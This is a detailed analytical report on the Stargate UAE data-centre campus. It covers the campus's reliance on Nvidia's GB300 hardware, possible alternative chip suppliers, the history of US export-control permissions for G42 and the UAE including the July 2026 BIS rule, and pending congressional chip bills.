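Nvidia may not be the campus's main problem. Submer said in late November that the Gulf's constraint was no longer money or advanced chips but the ability to power, house and operate the equipment, according to TradeArabia's *GCC's $93bn AI build-out to be 'decided by deployment not capital'* (2026). Submer sells cooling systems for data centres, so it has a commercial interest in this view. The effects of the war are harder to dismiss as marketing. Drones and missiles struck data centres in the UAE and Bahrain and knocked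 some digital services offline, as Liu and Eadicicco reported in *Trump helped build the Middle East’s AI ambitions*.

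## How far the campus depends on Nvidia's chips

The companies behind Stargate UAE have committed it to Nvidia's equipment, but nobody has announced which chips will fill the other 4 GW of the campus. The halls now nearing completion therefore rely almost entirely on Nvidia, much more than the parts that are still only planned. How long this reliance lasts depends on how much of a data centre the builder must alter to use different chips, and on whether other suppliers can deliver in Abu Dhabi.

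### What G42 is buying

A GB300 is a module with one Grace general-purpose processor and two Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Nvidia's design puts 36 of these modules into a rack called the GB300 NVL72. Lenovo lists its version of the rack as having 18 trays of two modules each, for a total of 72 GPUs, and nine trays of switches that pass data between the GPUs. Nvidia supplies the copper cabling at the back, which joins every GPU to every switch tray.

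A large AI model does not fit in one GPU's memory, so the operator splits it across many GPUs, which use these links to exchange intermediate results many times for each word of an answer. Nvidia's link, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes a second in each direction from each GPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. This lets the 72 GPUs in a rack work almost like one very large processor with about 20 terabytes of memory. For traffic between racks, each GPU gets 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, a ninth as much.

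In practice, a buyer switching from Nvidia has to replace whole racks. An AMD processor does not fit into a GB300 tray, and a rack with a few parts from other makers would lose the fast links that justify its price.

The purchase also includes software. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing programs that run on thousands of a GPU's small processing units at once, and it works only on Nvidia's GPUs. Since 2007, Nvidia and outside programmers have written many CUDA routines for the operations AI models use most. Most developers never write CUDA themselves but use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's routines on Nvidia hardware and AMD's on AMD hardware, so a model will usually run on either after modest changes.

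Getting a model to run fast on a new chip takes longer than getting it to run at all, because engineers tune its innermost routines to one chip's memory and links. If a model runs 20% slower on the new chips, its owner needs 25% more of them to serve the same users.

At Stargate UAE, the tenant, OpenAI, would do most of the work of adapting models to other chips. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to use 6 GW of AMD's GPUs over several years, so its engineers have to adapt its models to those chips anyway. Nvidia's CUDA software therefore probably ties the project to Nvidia less than it would if the tenant were smaller, such as an Emirati company with a few AI engineers.

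### What ties a building to one supplier

Cooling is the hardest thing to change. Lenovo rates a GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts and says liquid carries away about 90% of the heat, with fans removing the rest. Water flows through metal plates on the chips and then through a unit that passes the heat to the building's pipes. A hall designed for air cooling would need major rebuilding to take these racks.

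A hall designed for GB300s is more adaptable. Cerebras, an American company that makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, sells a computer called the CS-3. A cabinet with two of them draws up to 55 kilowatts and transfers about 92% of its heat to water, according to figures in Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). The building's pipes and outdoor cooling plant could probably serve either GB300s or CS-3s. But each CS-3 needs 100 litres of deionised water a minute, so the operator would have to change some of the plumbing inside the hall.

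The electrical supply does little to tie the campus to Nvidia, because the GB300 rack converts mains power to 50-volt direct current internally. Power density matters more, because one GB300 rack uses about as much power as two and a half Cerebras cabinets. A hall laid out for Nvidia might therefore run out of floor space for Cerebras cabinets before it ran out of electricity.

Lenovo builds its version to an Nvidia rack standard called MGX, which is unrelated to the Abu Dhabi fund of the same name. The GB300 also uses the same power and liquid-cooling arrangements as the earlier GB200 racks. This convenience gives customers a reason to stay with Nvidia when they replace old machines.

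To connect racks, Nvidia sells InfiniBand, a technology it dominates, and its own version of Ethernet, an open standard with many suppliers. Cisco's role in Stargate UAE suggests Ethernet for at least some of the site. An Ethernet network would be easier to keep than InfiniBand if the campus switched to another company's chips.

Nvidia also sells a program called Mission Control for running Grace Blackwell data centres, which manages both the computing jobs and the equipment. An operator that removed the racks would have to replace the program and retrain its staff, which would be inconvenient but cost little compared with the hardware.

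Most of the money goes into equipment that a builder can order late. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment and the building to house it typically cost $38 billion. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that. The other $12 billion pays for the building, land and utility works, most of which can outlast several generations of chips.

It is too late to switch chip suppliers for the first 200 MW, because doing so would leave finished halls empty. Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE* reported that, according to a G42 spokesperson, factories were already producing the modular parts and suppliers had delivered some of the equipment with long lead times.

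The choice of chips for the other 800 MW of Stargate UAE is less settled than the launch announcement suggests. The announcement named Nvidia's GB300, but its successor, Vera Rubin, is already shipping, and few buyers would want to fill a hall in 2028 with a product chosen in 2025. G42 and its partners will have to order something newer. Nvidia is the obvious supplier, but G42 and its partners could still pick another until they fix the design of those halls.

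The choice of chips is least settled for the remaining 4 GW. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE now intends to replace the single large site with a network of smaller, hardened ones. Because architects have to start again, they can design for whichever chips the tenants want.

### How many chips the campus needs

Two published estimates imply that the campus would need about 2 kilowatts of power per chip. *UAE chip deal* (Combs, 2025) reports that when the campus was announced, Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote that 5 GW would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Reuters gave a figure of 100,000 chips for the first 200 MW. At that rate, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025 would need 70 MW, and the 500,000 a year that the two governments reportedly discussed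 for the UAE would need another 1 GW each year.

Epoch AI's estimate of 253,000 H100-equivalents for the first 200 MW is consistent with this. On the 8-bit calculations Epoch uses for comparison, one GPU in a GB300 rack equals about 2.53 H100s, so the estimate implies 100,000 GPUs. These three figures may not be independent, since Epoch also draws on published reports.

The rack's power rating provides a better check. Lenovo's figure of 135 kilowatts for 72 GPUs works out to 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, or 2.15 at the rack's peak of 155 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, such as storage and networks, which raises the rated figure to 2.1 kilowatts. Two kilowatts per GPU is therefore about right for the computing equipment alone.

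Epoch assumes that cooling and electrical losses add another 20% at peak for the largest cloud companies and 40% for everyone else, which brings the whole site to 2.6 to 3.0 kilowatts per GPU. Abu Dhabi's summer heat makes the upper end more likely. In Saudi Arabia, Humain plans about 27,000 GPUs in up to 84 MW, according to Hancock, or up to 3.1 kilowatts each. SemiAnalysis has a lower all-in figure of 2.12 kilowatts, which includes a share of the cooling.

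A larger uncertainty is what Washington was counting. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The limit applied to each company separately, as Pietsch (2025) confirmed in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. But a GB300 in the strict sense contains two GPUs, and on that reading the approval was twice as large:

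| | 35,000 single GPUs | 35,000 modules of two GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 35,000 | 70,000 |
| Racks | 486 | 972 |
| Power at 2 kW per GPU | 70 MW | 140 MW |
| Power for the whole site, with cooling | 90–105 MW | 180–210 MW |
| Share of the first 200 MW | 35–52% | 70–105% |

The range in the last row reflects a further ambiguity, because the announced 200 MW may or may not include cooling.

The figure more likely counts individual GPUs than whole boards. The Commerce Department wrote of "chips", and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) described computing power equal to 35,000 "processors". Neither word fits a board that carries three chips. Epoch AI notes the same ambiguity in GB200 counts and finds that industry sources usually mean individual GPUs. The department did not define its unit, however, so the larger number remains possible.

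Two days after the approval, Semafor reported that G42 had "clinched" the Nvidia chips it needed for the first phase of the campus. That is hard to accept if the first phase means 200 MW, because 35,000 GPUs would have left between half and two-thirds of that capacity unused. The report would be right if the 35,000 were modules and the 200 MW included cooling. It would also be right if "first phase" meant only one of the two halls, since 35,000 GPUs and their cooling need roughly 100 MW.

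G42 may also not have had to buy all the chips itself. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or the two together acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about as many as 200 MW can power. G42 did not expect the 35,000 chips to be enough for long. Talal Al Kaissi, who had negotiated with the Commerce Department, told Semafor that the campus was "going to require a lot more".

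G42 is no longer limited to 35,000 chips. Since July 2026 it has been able to buy the most advanced processors without a cap, though with conditions, according to Mattone (2026) in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* ("Trump unblocks chips for the Emirates, despite the Chinese risk"). Stargate UAE would need about five years to fill its gigawatt at 100,000 chips a year, well beyond the target of 2028, but one year at 500,000. Newer GPUs tend to draw more power, so later halls will need fewer chips per megawatt than these estimates assume.

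G42 also has little leverage over Nvidia. At Epoch's typical costs, servers and networks for the first 200 MW would come to about $5.2 billion. Even if all of that went to Nvidia, it would be less than 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026. If chips ran short, larger customers would have more bargaining power.

### The other suppliers

G42 was looking for chip suppliers other than Nvidia more than a year before Huang resigned. In September 2025, a person with direct knowledge of the talks said the company wanted AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm to supply some of the campus's computing, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). There is little public sign that these talks have led to orders for the campus.

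Cerebras has the closest relationship with G42, which owns a stake in the company. The two had already built the Condor Galaxy series of supercomputers in the United States. In June 2026, *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reported that G42 had agreed to deploy another Cerebras-powered supercomputer in India. G42 clearly knows how to run these machines, but it has yet to announce a large installation of them in Abu Dhabi.

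Cerebras has also become less of a rival to Nvidia. On 1 December 2026, the companies announced a multiyear collaboration to answer users' requests using both companies' machines. Nvidia's GB300 racks process the request, which takes a lot of calculation. Cerebras's CS-3 then generates the answer a piece at a time, rereading the model's weights from memory for each piece.

The work is divided this way because the machines' memory differs. Voltgrid News reports that a CS-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, against 20 terabytes in a GB300 rack, but the CS-3 can read its memory about 36 times as fast as the whole rack can read its own. An operator that adopted the combined design would need fewer Nvidia GPUs for the same work, but it would still need some. The companies have not published how many of each machine it would need. Cerebras plans to extend the design to Nvidia's Vera Rubin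 in 2027, so an operator that diversified this way would continue to use Nvidia's chips.

AMD is the most direct substitute because its GPUs do the same jobs as Nvidia's, including training. SemiAnalysis uses Nvidia's GB300 rack as the upper reference point for AMD's MI355X in its tests of AI coding agents, which suggests Nvidia still had the stronger product of that generation. AMD has since designed Helios, a rack that also joins 72 GPUs. According to *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (Amir, 2026), AMD is also pursuing the split between reading and writing through a partnership, whereas Nvidia paid $20 billion for similar technology.

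OpenAI has a contract with AMD, so Stargate UAE could plausibly use AMD's chips, but no order for the campus was public in early December. Nor was any order from Qualcomm, which is best known for phone processors and is a much smaller supplier of AI chips for data centres.

The cloud companies could do more to reduce the campus's dependence on Nvidia because they design their own AI processors. Google has TPUs, Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. In September 2025, Semafor named all three as possible tenants, along with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Google and Microsoft were furthest along in the talks.

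The campus's dependence on Nvidia will vary heavily with which companies sign. When Epoch AI has no direct evidence of the chips in a data centre, it assumes a recent Google site contains TPUs, but a Microsoft site from mid-2025 contains Nvidia's B200s. xAI also relies on Nvidia and will use its chips in the 500 MW data centre it plans with Humain in Saudi Arabia. If Google and Amazon took 2 GW of the campus and used only their own processors, Nvidia's share could fall to 60%. That is optimistic, since both companies also rent Nvidia GPUs to customers.

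A tenant with its own chips may also want a different building design. That possibility is a good reason to find tenants before designing the later sites. Amazon's standard data centres, for example, can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips without the large outdoor cooling equipment typical of AI sites, although Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power. So far, none of the cloud companies has announced a lease on the campus or a plan to install its own chips there.

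Recent deals have mostly strengthened Abu Dhabi's ties with Nvidia. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi company Aleria was deploying the chips in August 2026. The expansion included one of the region's first Vera Rubin systems and a data centre in the United States. A week earlier, G42 had joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started, according to Combs's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026). Membership does not oblige G42 to buy anything, but it suggests that the company is not trying to move away from Nvidia.

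### Why another supplier would not remove the need for US permission

A second supplier would protect the campus against trouble that affects only Nvidia, such as a faulty product, a long review of its shipments or a penalty that restricted its exports. Khazna's halls take about a year and a half to build, so G42 could choose a different chipmaker for a hall started in 2027 without much delay, but it could not switch suppliers in time for a hall expecting GB300s next month.

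Buying from other American suppliers, such as AMD or Cerebras, would do little to protect the campus from a change of policy in Washington, because US export controls apply to advanced chips according to their performance, whichever company designed them. The 2025 approval accordingly set a quantity of computing "equivalent" to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which G42 could presumably have bought partly from AMD or Cerebras. A cut to that quantity would have applied to their chips as well.

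Chinese chipmakers are the only large suppliers outside this system, but buying from them would break Abu Dhabi's promise to Washington and risk the permission the rest of the campus depends on. Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras, Google and Amazon also rely largely on the same factories, since Taiwan's TSMC makes their main AI processors.

If a cloud company installed its own chips at the campus, that company, rather than G42, would have to satisfy the US government. When G42 buys GPUs, US officials have to trust an Emirati company with them. They may find it easier to approve Google installing TPUs in a hall rented from G42, because an American company would own the chips and control access to them. The hall would still be in Abu Dhabi, and the US government could still block later shipments.

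## How the UAE gained US permission to buy the chips

Until July 2026, G42 needed a US licence for every advanced chip it imported. It can now order as many chips as it likes without a licence, but this permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government extends it. The US government loosened its controls in stages. In return, G42 and the UAE government gave up Chinese suppliers, promised to invest in America and let US officials monitor their data centres.

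### The licence requirement and the worry about China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to many other countries, including the UAE, because Chinese buyers might otherwise get the chips through a third country. BIS groups countries by the risks it sees in them, and the requirement covered the UAE because the country was in Country Group D:4, which concerns missile technology. BIS described this status in the rule that ended it, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

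Much of the worry centred on G42, which had bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist. *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by the Senate Banking Democrats, collects more serious allegations. US intelligence officials reportedly found that G42 had provided technology that China used to improve its missiles, and the US government considered blacklisting G42 as well. The report is partisan and takes these claims from newspapers, so they are hard to check. The report also describes a fear that China might gain access to the computers in any large Emirati data centre and use them to develop weapons. A Chinese user could do that over a network while the chips stayed in Abu Dhabi, so customs checks would not be enough.

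G42 responded by building closer ties with the United States. In December 2023 Peng Xiao said G42 would phase out purchases from Huawei (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft invested in the company the following April, after G42 removed Huawei equipment from its operations. The deal gave Microsoft a seat on G42's board and the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The Senate Democrats doubt that the break with China was complete, because G42 reportedly moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm.

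In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped the number of chips the UAE could buy. It put the UAE in the middle of three tiers of countries, along with Switzerland, India, Saudi Arabia and Israel (The National, 2025). The Trump administration rescinded the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. This removed the cap, but because the UAE remained in Country Group D:4, sales still needed licences, which Washington could refuse.

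### The bargain of May 2025

The two governments signed an AI agreement on 15 May 2025, the day they unveiled the campus. Their announcements did not specify a number of chips. The widely quoted figure of 500,000 a year comes from Freifeld's Reuters report, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, which cites two unnamed sources who described a preliminary deal. The deal would run from 2025 through at least 2027, and possibly until 2030, for a total of 1.5 million to 3 million chips. G42 would receive a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that might build data centres in the UAE.

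David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued for selling the chips. After meeting Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, he wrote that US companies still had the best technology but were "no longer the only game in town" (Fortune, *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, 2025). On this view, a refusal would push the Gulf towards Chinese suppliers. Malay Mail (2025) noted, alongside the Reuters report, that the draft deal also met opposition over national security and control of the technology. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether security checks in Abu Dhabi could keep Chinese users off the machines.

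Besides cutting its AI ties with China, the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as its own. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) described this promise as part of the AI agreement. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to America's and to protect US technology against diversion, which means giving chips, or the use of them, to a buyer Washington has not approved. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the two governments would also strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, which establish who is renting the computers.

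Taken literally, the promise to match data centres would require the UAE to support another 5 GW in America once its 5 GW campus is finished. The promise may be much easier to meet in practice, because the UAE can finance data centres instead of building them and neither government has published a way of measuring the match. For example, if the UAE put up a tenth of the money for a large American site, it is unclear whether the whole site or only a tenth of it would count.

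The agreement also supported an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would average $140 billion a year, four times the UAE's total direct investment in America in 2023, which the White House put at $35 billion. In July 2026 BIS put the UAE's direct investment at more than $1 trillion. The BIS and White House figures can hardly measure the same thing, and the BIS figure probably includes pledges or other kinds of holdings. The pledge shows how much Abu Dhabi wanted the relationship, but it is a poor measure of how much money has arrived.

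### A year from agreement to delivery

The May announcements left the details of the security checks for later, and the talks continued for months. In June 2025 Reuters reported that the campus deal was far from finalised, in an article that the Senate Banking Democrats cite. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported in October that G42 was still negotiating for chips and stressing its security arrangements. It quoted the founder of the consultancy Ziemba Insights, who thought Trump might be more interested in selling slightly weaker chips to China. She wrote that if Washington was serious about selling American AI systems abroad, it had to "allow countries to buy".

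Microsoft obtained permission before G42 did. On 3 November 2025 it announced that it would ship Nvidia's most advanced chips to the UAE as part of a $15.2 billion investment there. *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2025) noted that Trump had said such chips would not leave the United States. The order of the approvals suggests that US officials cared about who owned the chips as well as where they were located.

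Sixteen days later the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. G42's allowance was about a third of its yearly share under the reported agreement. The department required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with them when the department announced the approval. The UAE's ambassador in Washington linked the decision to his country's investments in American data centres, energy and chipmaking (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

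G42 said it would govern the chips through its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance controls it had developed under BIS guidelines. In the same statement, reproduced in AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*, Peng Xiao promised that G42 would keep matching in the US what it built in the UAE.

By February 2026 G42 was also building a monitoring system to American specifications. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official for economic affairs, told Congress that the system would let officials in Washington check that nobody was using G42's Emirati clusters in breach of export rules. He called it "unprecedented", TNW reported.

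The Senate Democrats see a conflict of interest, because G42 owns the framework and could shape its standards to help itself buy more chips. Whether the monitoring is a real safeguard depends largely on whether US officials see direct records of who uses the computers or only summaries from G42. Direct records would be much stronger evidence, but public descriptions do not make clear which the officials receive.

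Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* cited the ambassador as saying that the first chips under the agreement reached the UAE in May 2026. That was a year after the two governments announced the agreement and six months after G42's authorisation. The chips were probably for the campus, because Peng Xiao had said in January that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW of Stargate UAE into service.

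### What the July 2026 rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced this system for a small group of buyers on 10 July 2026. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's standing as a Major Defense Partner, a status the US granted it in 2024, and its support during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Sheikh Tahnoun had approached the White House directly after the war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. The war, which also endangered the campus, therefore helped Abu Dhabi get chips for it.

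The UAE left Country Group D:4, along with a similar group for chemical and biological weapons, and joined Country Group A:5, the list of close partners. India, South Korea and many European countries are also in A:5. Most of them belong to international bodies that coordinate export controls, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime. The UAE belongs to none of the four bodies that BIS records in the same table as A:5, so its place in A:5 depends on its relations with Washington more than theirs does.

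Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the need for chip licences. In other A:5 countries, BIS does not enforce the requirement unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Buyers in the UAE, however, still need a licence for advanced chips unless they are government agencies or are named on a new list, Supplement No. 8. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* drew attention to this "advanced-computing carve-out", although press reports described the hardware as licence-free for the UAE.

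The Federal Register text treats recipients in the UAE as follows:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips and servers | Other controlled goods | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Licence exception available | None |
| G42 and its cloud business Core42 | No licence | Normal rules | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Licence exception available | None |
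| MGX, the state-backed investment fund | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | Normal rules | None stated |
| Everyone else | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list | Normal rules | Not applicable |

"Advanced chips and servers" covers the most powerful AI processors, a class just below them, computers containing either, and related software and technical information. The rule sets no limit on quantity.

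The licence exception in the third column is the Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing permission for military goods, some satellites and equipment with both civilian and military uses. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, G42 does not have it. BIS wanted data-centre operators to be able to import security equipment such as thermal cameras. At Stargate UAE, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle, which will operate the site, can import controlled cameras under the exception, but G42, which is building it, cannot.

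The approval for government agencies does not cover contractors or state-owned companies such as Mubadala. Aleria, which was deploying Nvidia chips in August, was not on the July list either, so it would have needed a licence for any chips it imported into the UAE unless BIS had since added it. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary developing the Stargate site, is also not listed. BIS approved all subsidiaries of the American companies, but only one of G42's, G42 Cloud Technology. This should not matter if Khazna owns only the buildings, but it could if Khazna also took delivery of the servers.

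The rule gives MGX a limited advantage. One sentence in its introduction promises MGX's applications favourable review, but BIS can still refuse any of them. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised this treatment because MGX had used a digital currency linked to Trump's family for a $2 billion investment, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported.

Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not require him to consult the Defense Department, which normally helps review export licences and might raise military objections.

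BIS estimated that the whole rule would save about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork. Those savings are small, and the main benefit to G42 and its partners is that they no longer have to wait for a licence decision that could go against them.

### The conditions that remain

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are approved. G42 cannot import chips and pass them to an unlisted Emirati company without a new licence, because the controls also cover transfers within the country. The Federal Register text does not separately discuss customers who rent computing time over a network, which is how most people will use the campus. Their treatment depends largely on the general rules about who counts as an end user and what the computers may be used for.

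Older prohibitions also remain in force after approval. Part 744 of the export regulations requires licences for certain dangerous uses, such as work on weapons, and for certain buyers, including companies on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. A Chinese firm's branch in Abu Dhabi therefore still needs a licence for these chips, despite the UAE's new status.

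Exporters do much of the checking. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advised companies to keep screening buyers against US sanctions and blacklists, examine how the buyers will use the goods, and keep records. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities.

It is less clear whether the security and reporting requirements of November 2025 still apply. BIS attached them to G42's authorisation for 35,000 chips, and G42's entry on the July list does not repeat them. They may continue under that authorisation or under the agreement between the governments, which neither has published in full. G42 has a strong reason to keep following them anyway, since BIS considers a company's compliance record when deciding on new approvals.

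The expiry date is the most demanding condition for G42. Under the BIS rule, G42 and Core42 have 270 days from the rule's start to "become U.S. companies", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. If they miss the deadline, they must apply to keep their status. BIS did not define the phrase, which could mean American owners, an American headquarters or both.

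In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was a new company based in the US. G42 declined to comment, and its executives had made no final decision, according to TNW. A sale would be a big step for a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. Even Microsoft's freedom to import chips into the UAE depends on a list that BIS can edit, so TNW went too far in arguing that American ownership would turn a licence into "a property right".

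### An order for 50,000 more GPUs

Suppose G42 orders another 50,000 GB300 GPUs for Stargate UAE, enough for roughly 100 MW of computing equipment. Under the rules at the start of 2025, the exporter would have had to apply for a licence and tell BIS who would receive and use the chips. BIS could have refused, approved fewer chips or added conditions, and G42 would not have known when to expect an answer.

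By December 2025 G42 had authorisation to buy 35,000 chips. If it had already committed these to other halls, the whole new order would have needed another approval. Even if it had not used any, the order would have exceeded the authorisation by 15,000 chips, assuming that BIS counted each GPU as one chip.

In December 2026 the exporter can ship without a licence if it can confirm five things:

1. The GPUs and their servers are among the products that the exemption covers. GB300s are.
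2. The final recipient is on the list. G42 is.
3. Every end user is on the list. OpenAI and Oracle both are, so the planned use of Stargate UAE passes.
4. Nothing in Part 744 requires a licence, for example because the exporter knows of a prohibited use.
5. The chips will ship before G42's approval expires.

The last condition is the most likely to cause trouble. An order placed in early December leaves four months for delivery, and the rule has no exception for chips that G42 orders before 6 April but receives later. If Nvidia had shipped only 20,000 GPUs by that date, the other 30,000 would need a licence unless BIS had renewed the approval. Nvidia would also have to decide whether to build servers for a customer that might not be allowed to receive them.

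If G42 loses its approval, the partners could keep filling the halls by having Oracle or OpenAI import the later chips, because neither company's approval has an end date. G42 would then provide the building and power without owning the equipment. Epoch AI expects G42 to own the chips, so this change would require the American partner to find billions of dollars. It would also work only if G42 did not count as an end user.

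### What BIS could reverse

Approved buyers no longer need Washington's permission for each shipment. This exemption has no end date for the American companies, which matter most to the campus because they are its intended tenants. All five possible tenants that Semafor named in 2025 are on the approved list. G42's exemption does expire, but this therefore threatens its plans to own chips and sell computing more than it threatens the campus's overall supply.

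BIS could undo all of this as quickly as it acted in July. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it does not have to announce such rules in advance or invite public comment. The July rule took effect on 10 July, four days before the official text appeared in print. BIS could issue another rule to remove a company, set an annual limit or return the UAE to Country Group D:4, without a vote in Congress. G42's approval will end without a new rule if BIS does nothing.

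A new rule would have much less effect on chips already in Abu Dhabi. The licence requirement applies when someone exports equipment or transfers it to a new user, so restoring the requirement would stop the next delivery but leave working halls running. Operators would be affected gradually, as they needed to replace broken GPUs or wanted a newer generation. Each delivery makes the campus a little less vulnerable to a change of policy, but by December 2026 the UAE had been receiving chips under the agreement for only about seven months.

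The Nvidia turmoil changed none of these permissions, which apply to chip buyers, not a particular chipmaker, but it made the timing awkward for G42. The Commerce Department must decide on the company's future access by April 2027, while senators are asking Lutnick, who runs the department, to explain how it oversaw Nvidia's exports.

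## Whether the scandal could make Washington restrict the UAE again

The Nvidia scandal strengthened support in Congress for several chip bills, but these mainly target China. In early December 2026 lawmakers were attaching three of them to the annual defence bill. Only one of the three, the Chip Security Act, would cover chips bound for the UAE, and it would require checks on the chips' location but would not forbid their sale. The executive branch could do the campus more harm. On 19 November it brought in a rule restricting chips for foreign data centres that have large Chinese customers.

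### What Schumer and Moolenaar asked for

On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, Chuck Schumer demanded to know what the Trump administration had done after learning of Huang's relationship, and whether anyone had told officials not to investigate, as Mollenkamp reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026). After Nvidia reinstated Huang, Schumer accused him of illegally shipping "extremely advanced chips to China" and said Congress must quickly pass a law against such sales, according to AsiaOne's *Schumer accuses Nvidia CEO of violating US export control law* (2026). The following week, Huang told senators that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

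John Moolenaar and the chairmen of the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees asked to question both Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, as well as Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. Their statement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), urged Congress to add four bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. Neither Schumer nor Moolenaar called for new limits on the UAE in these statements.

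Most of this agenda predates the scandal. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in April 2026 with Elizabeth Warren and four others, making three senators from each party. Schumer helped introduce the MATCH Act (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). By mid-July lawmakers were moving three China-focused measures into the NDAA, and Beijing was denouncing them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the NDAA and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

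The scandal seems to have improved the bills' chances more than it changed their content. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, had lobbied to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. On 3 December 2026, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach three of the bills to defence legislation. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. A Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) said it was the first time Scott had signalled his support.

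House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the measures, and they expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers then had to vote on it and Trump to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so whatever is in the final text will very probably become law.

### What the three bills would do to a sale in Abu Dhabi

The table combines the bills' published texts with Faisal's account of what negotiators changed.

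| Bill | What it would do | Chips for G42 or OpenAI in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Sale unaffected |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify that AI chips sent abroad have not gone to a forbidden destination | Covered, as in every foreign country; sale still allowed |
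| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China and other countries of concern | Not covered |

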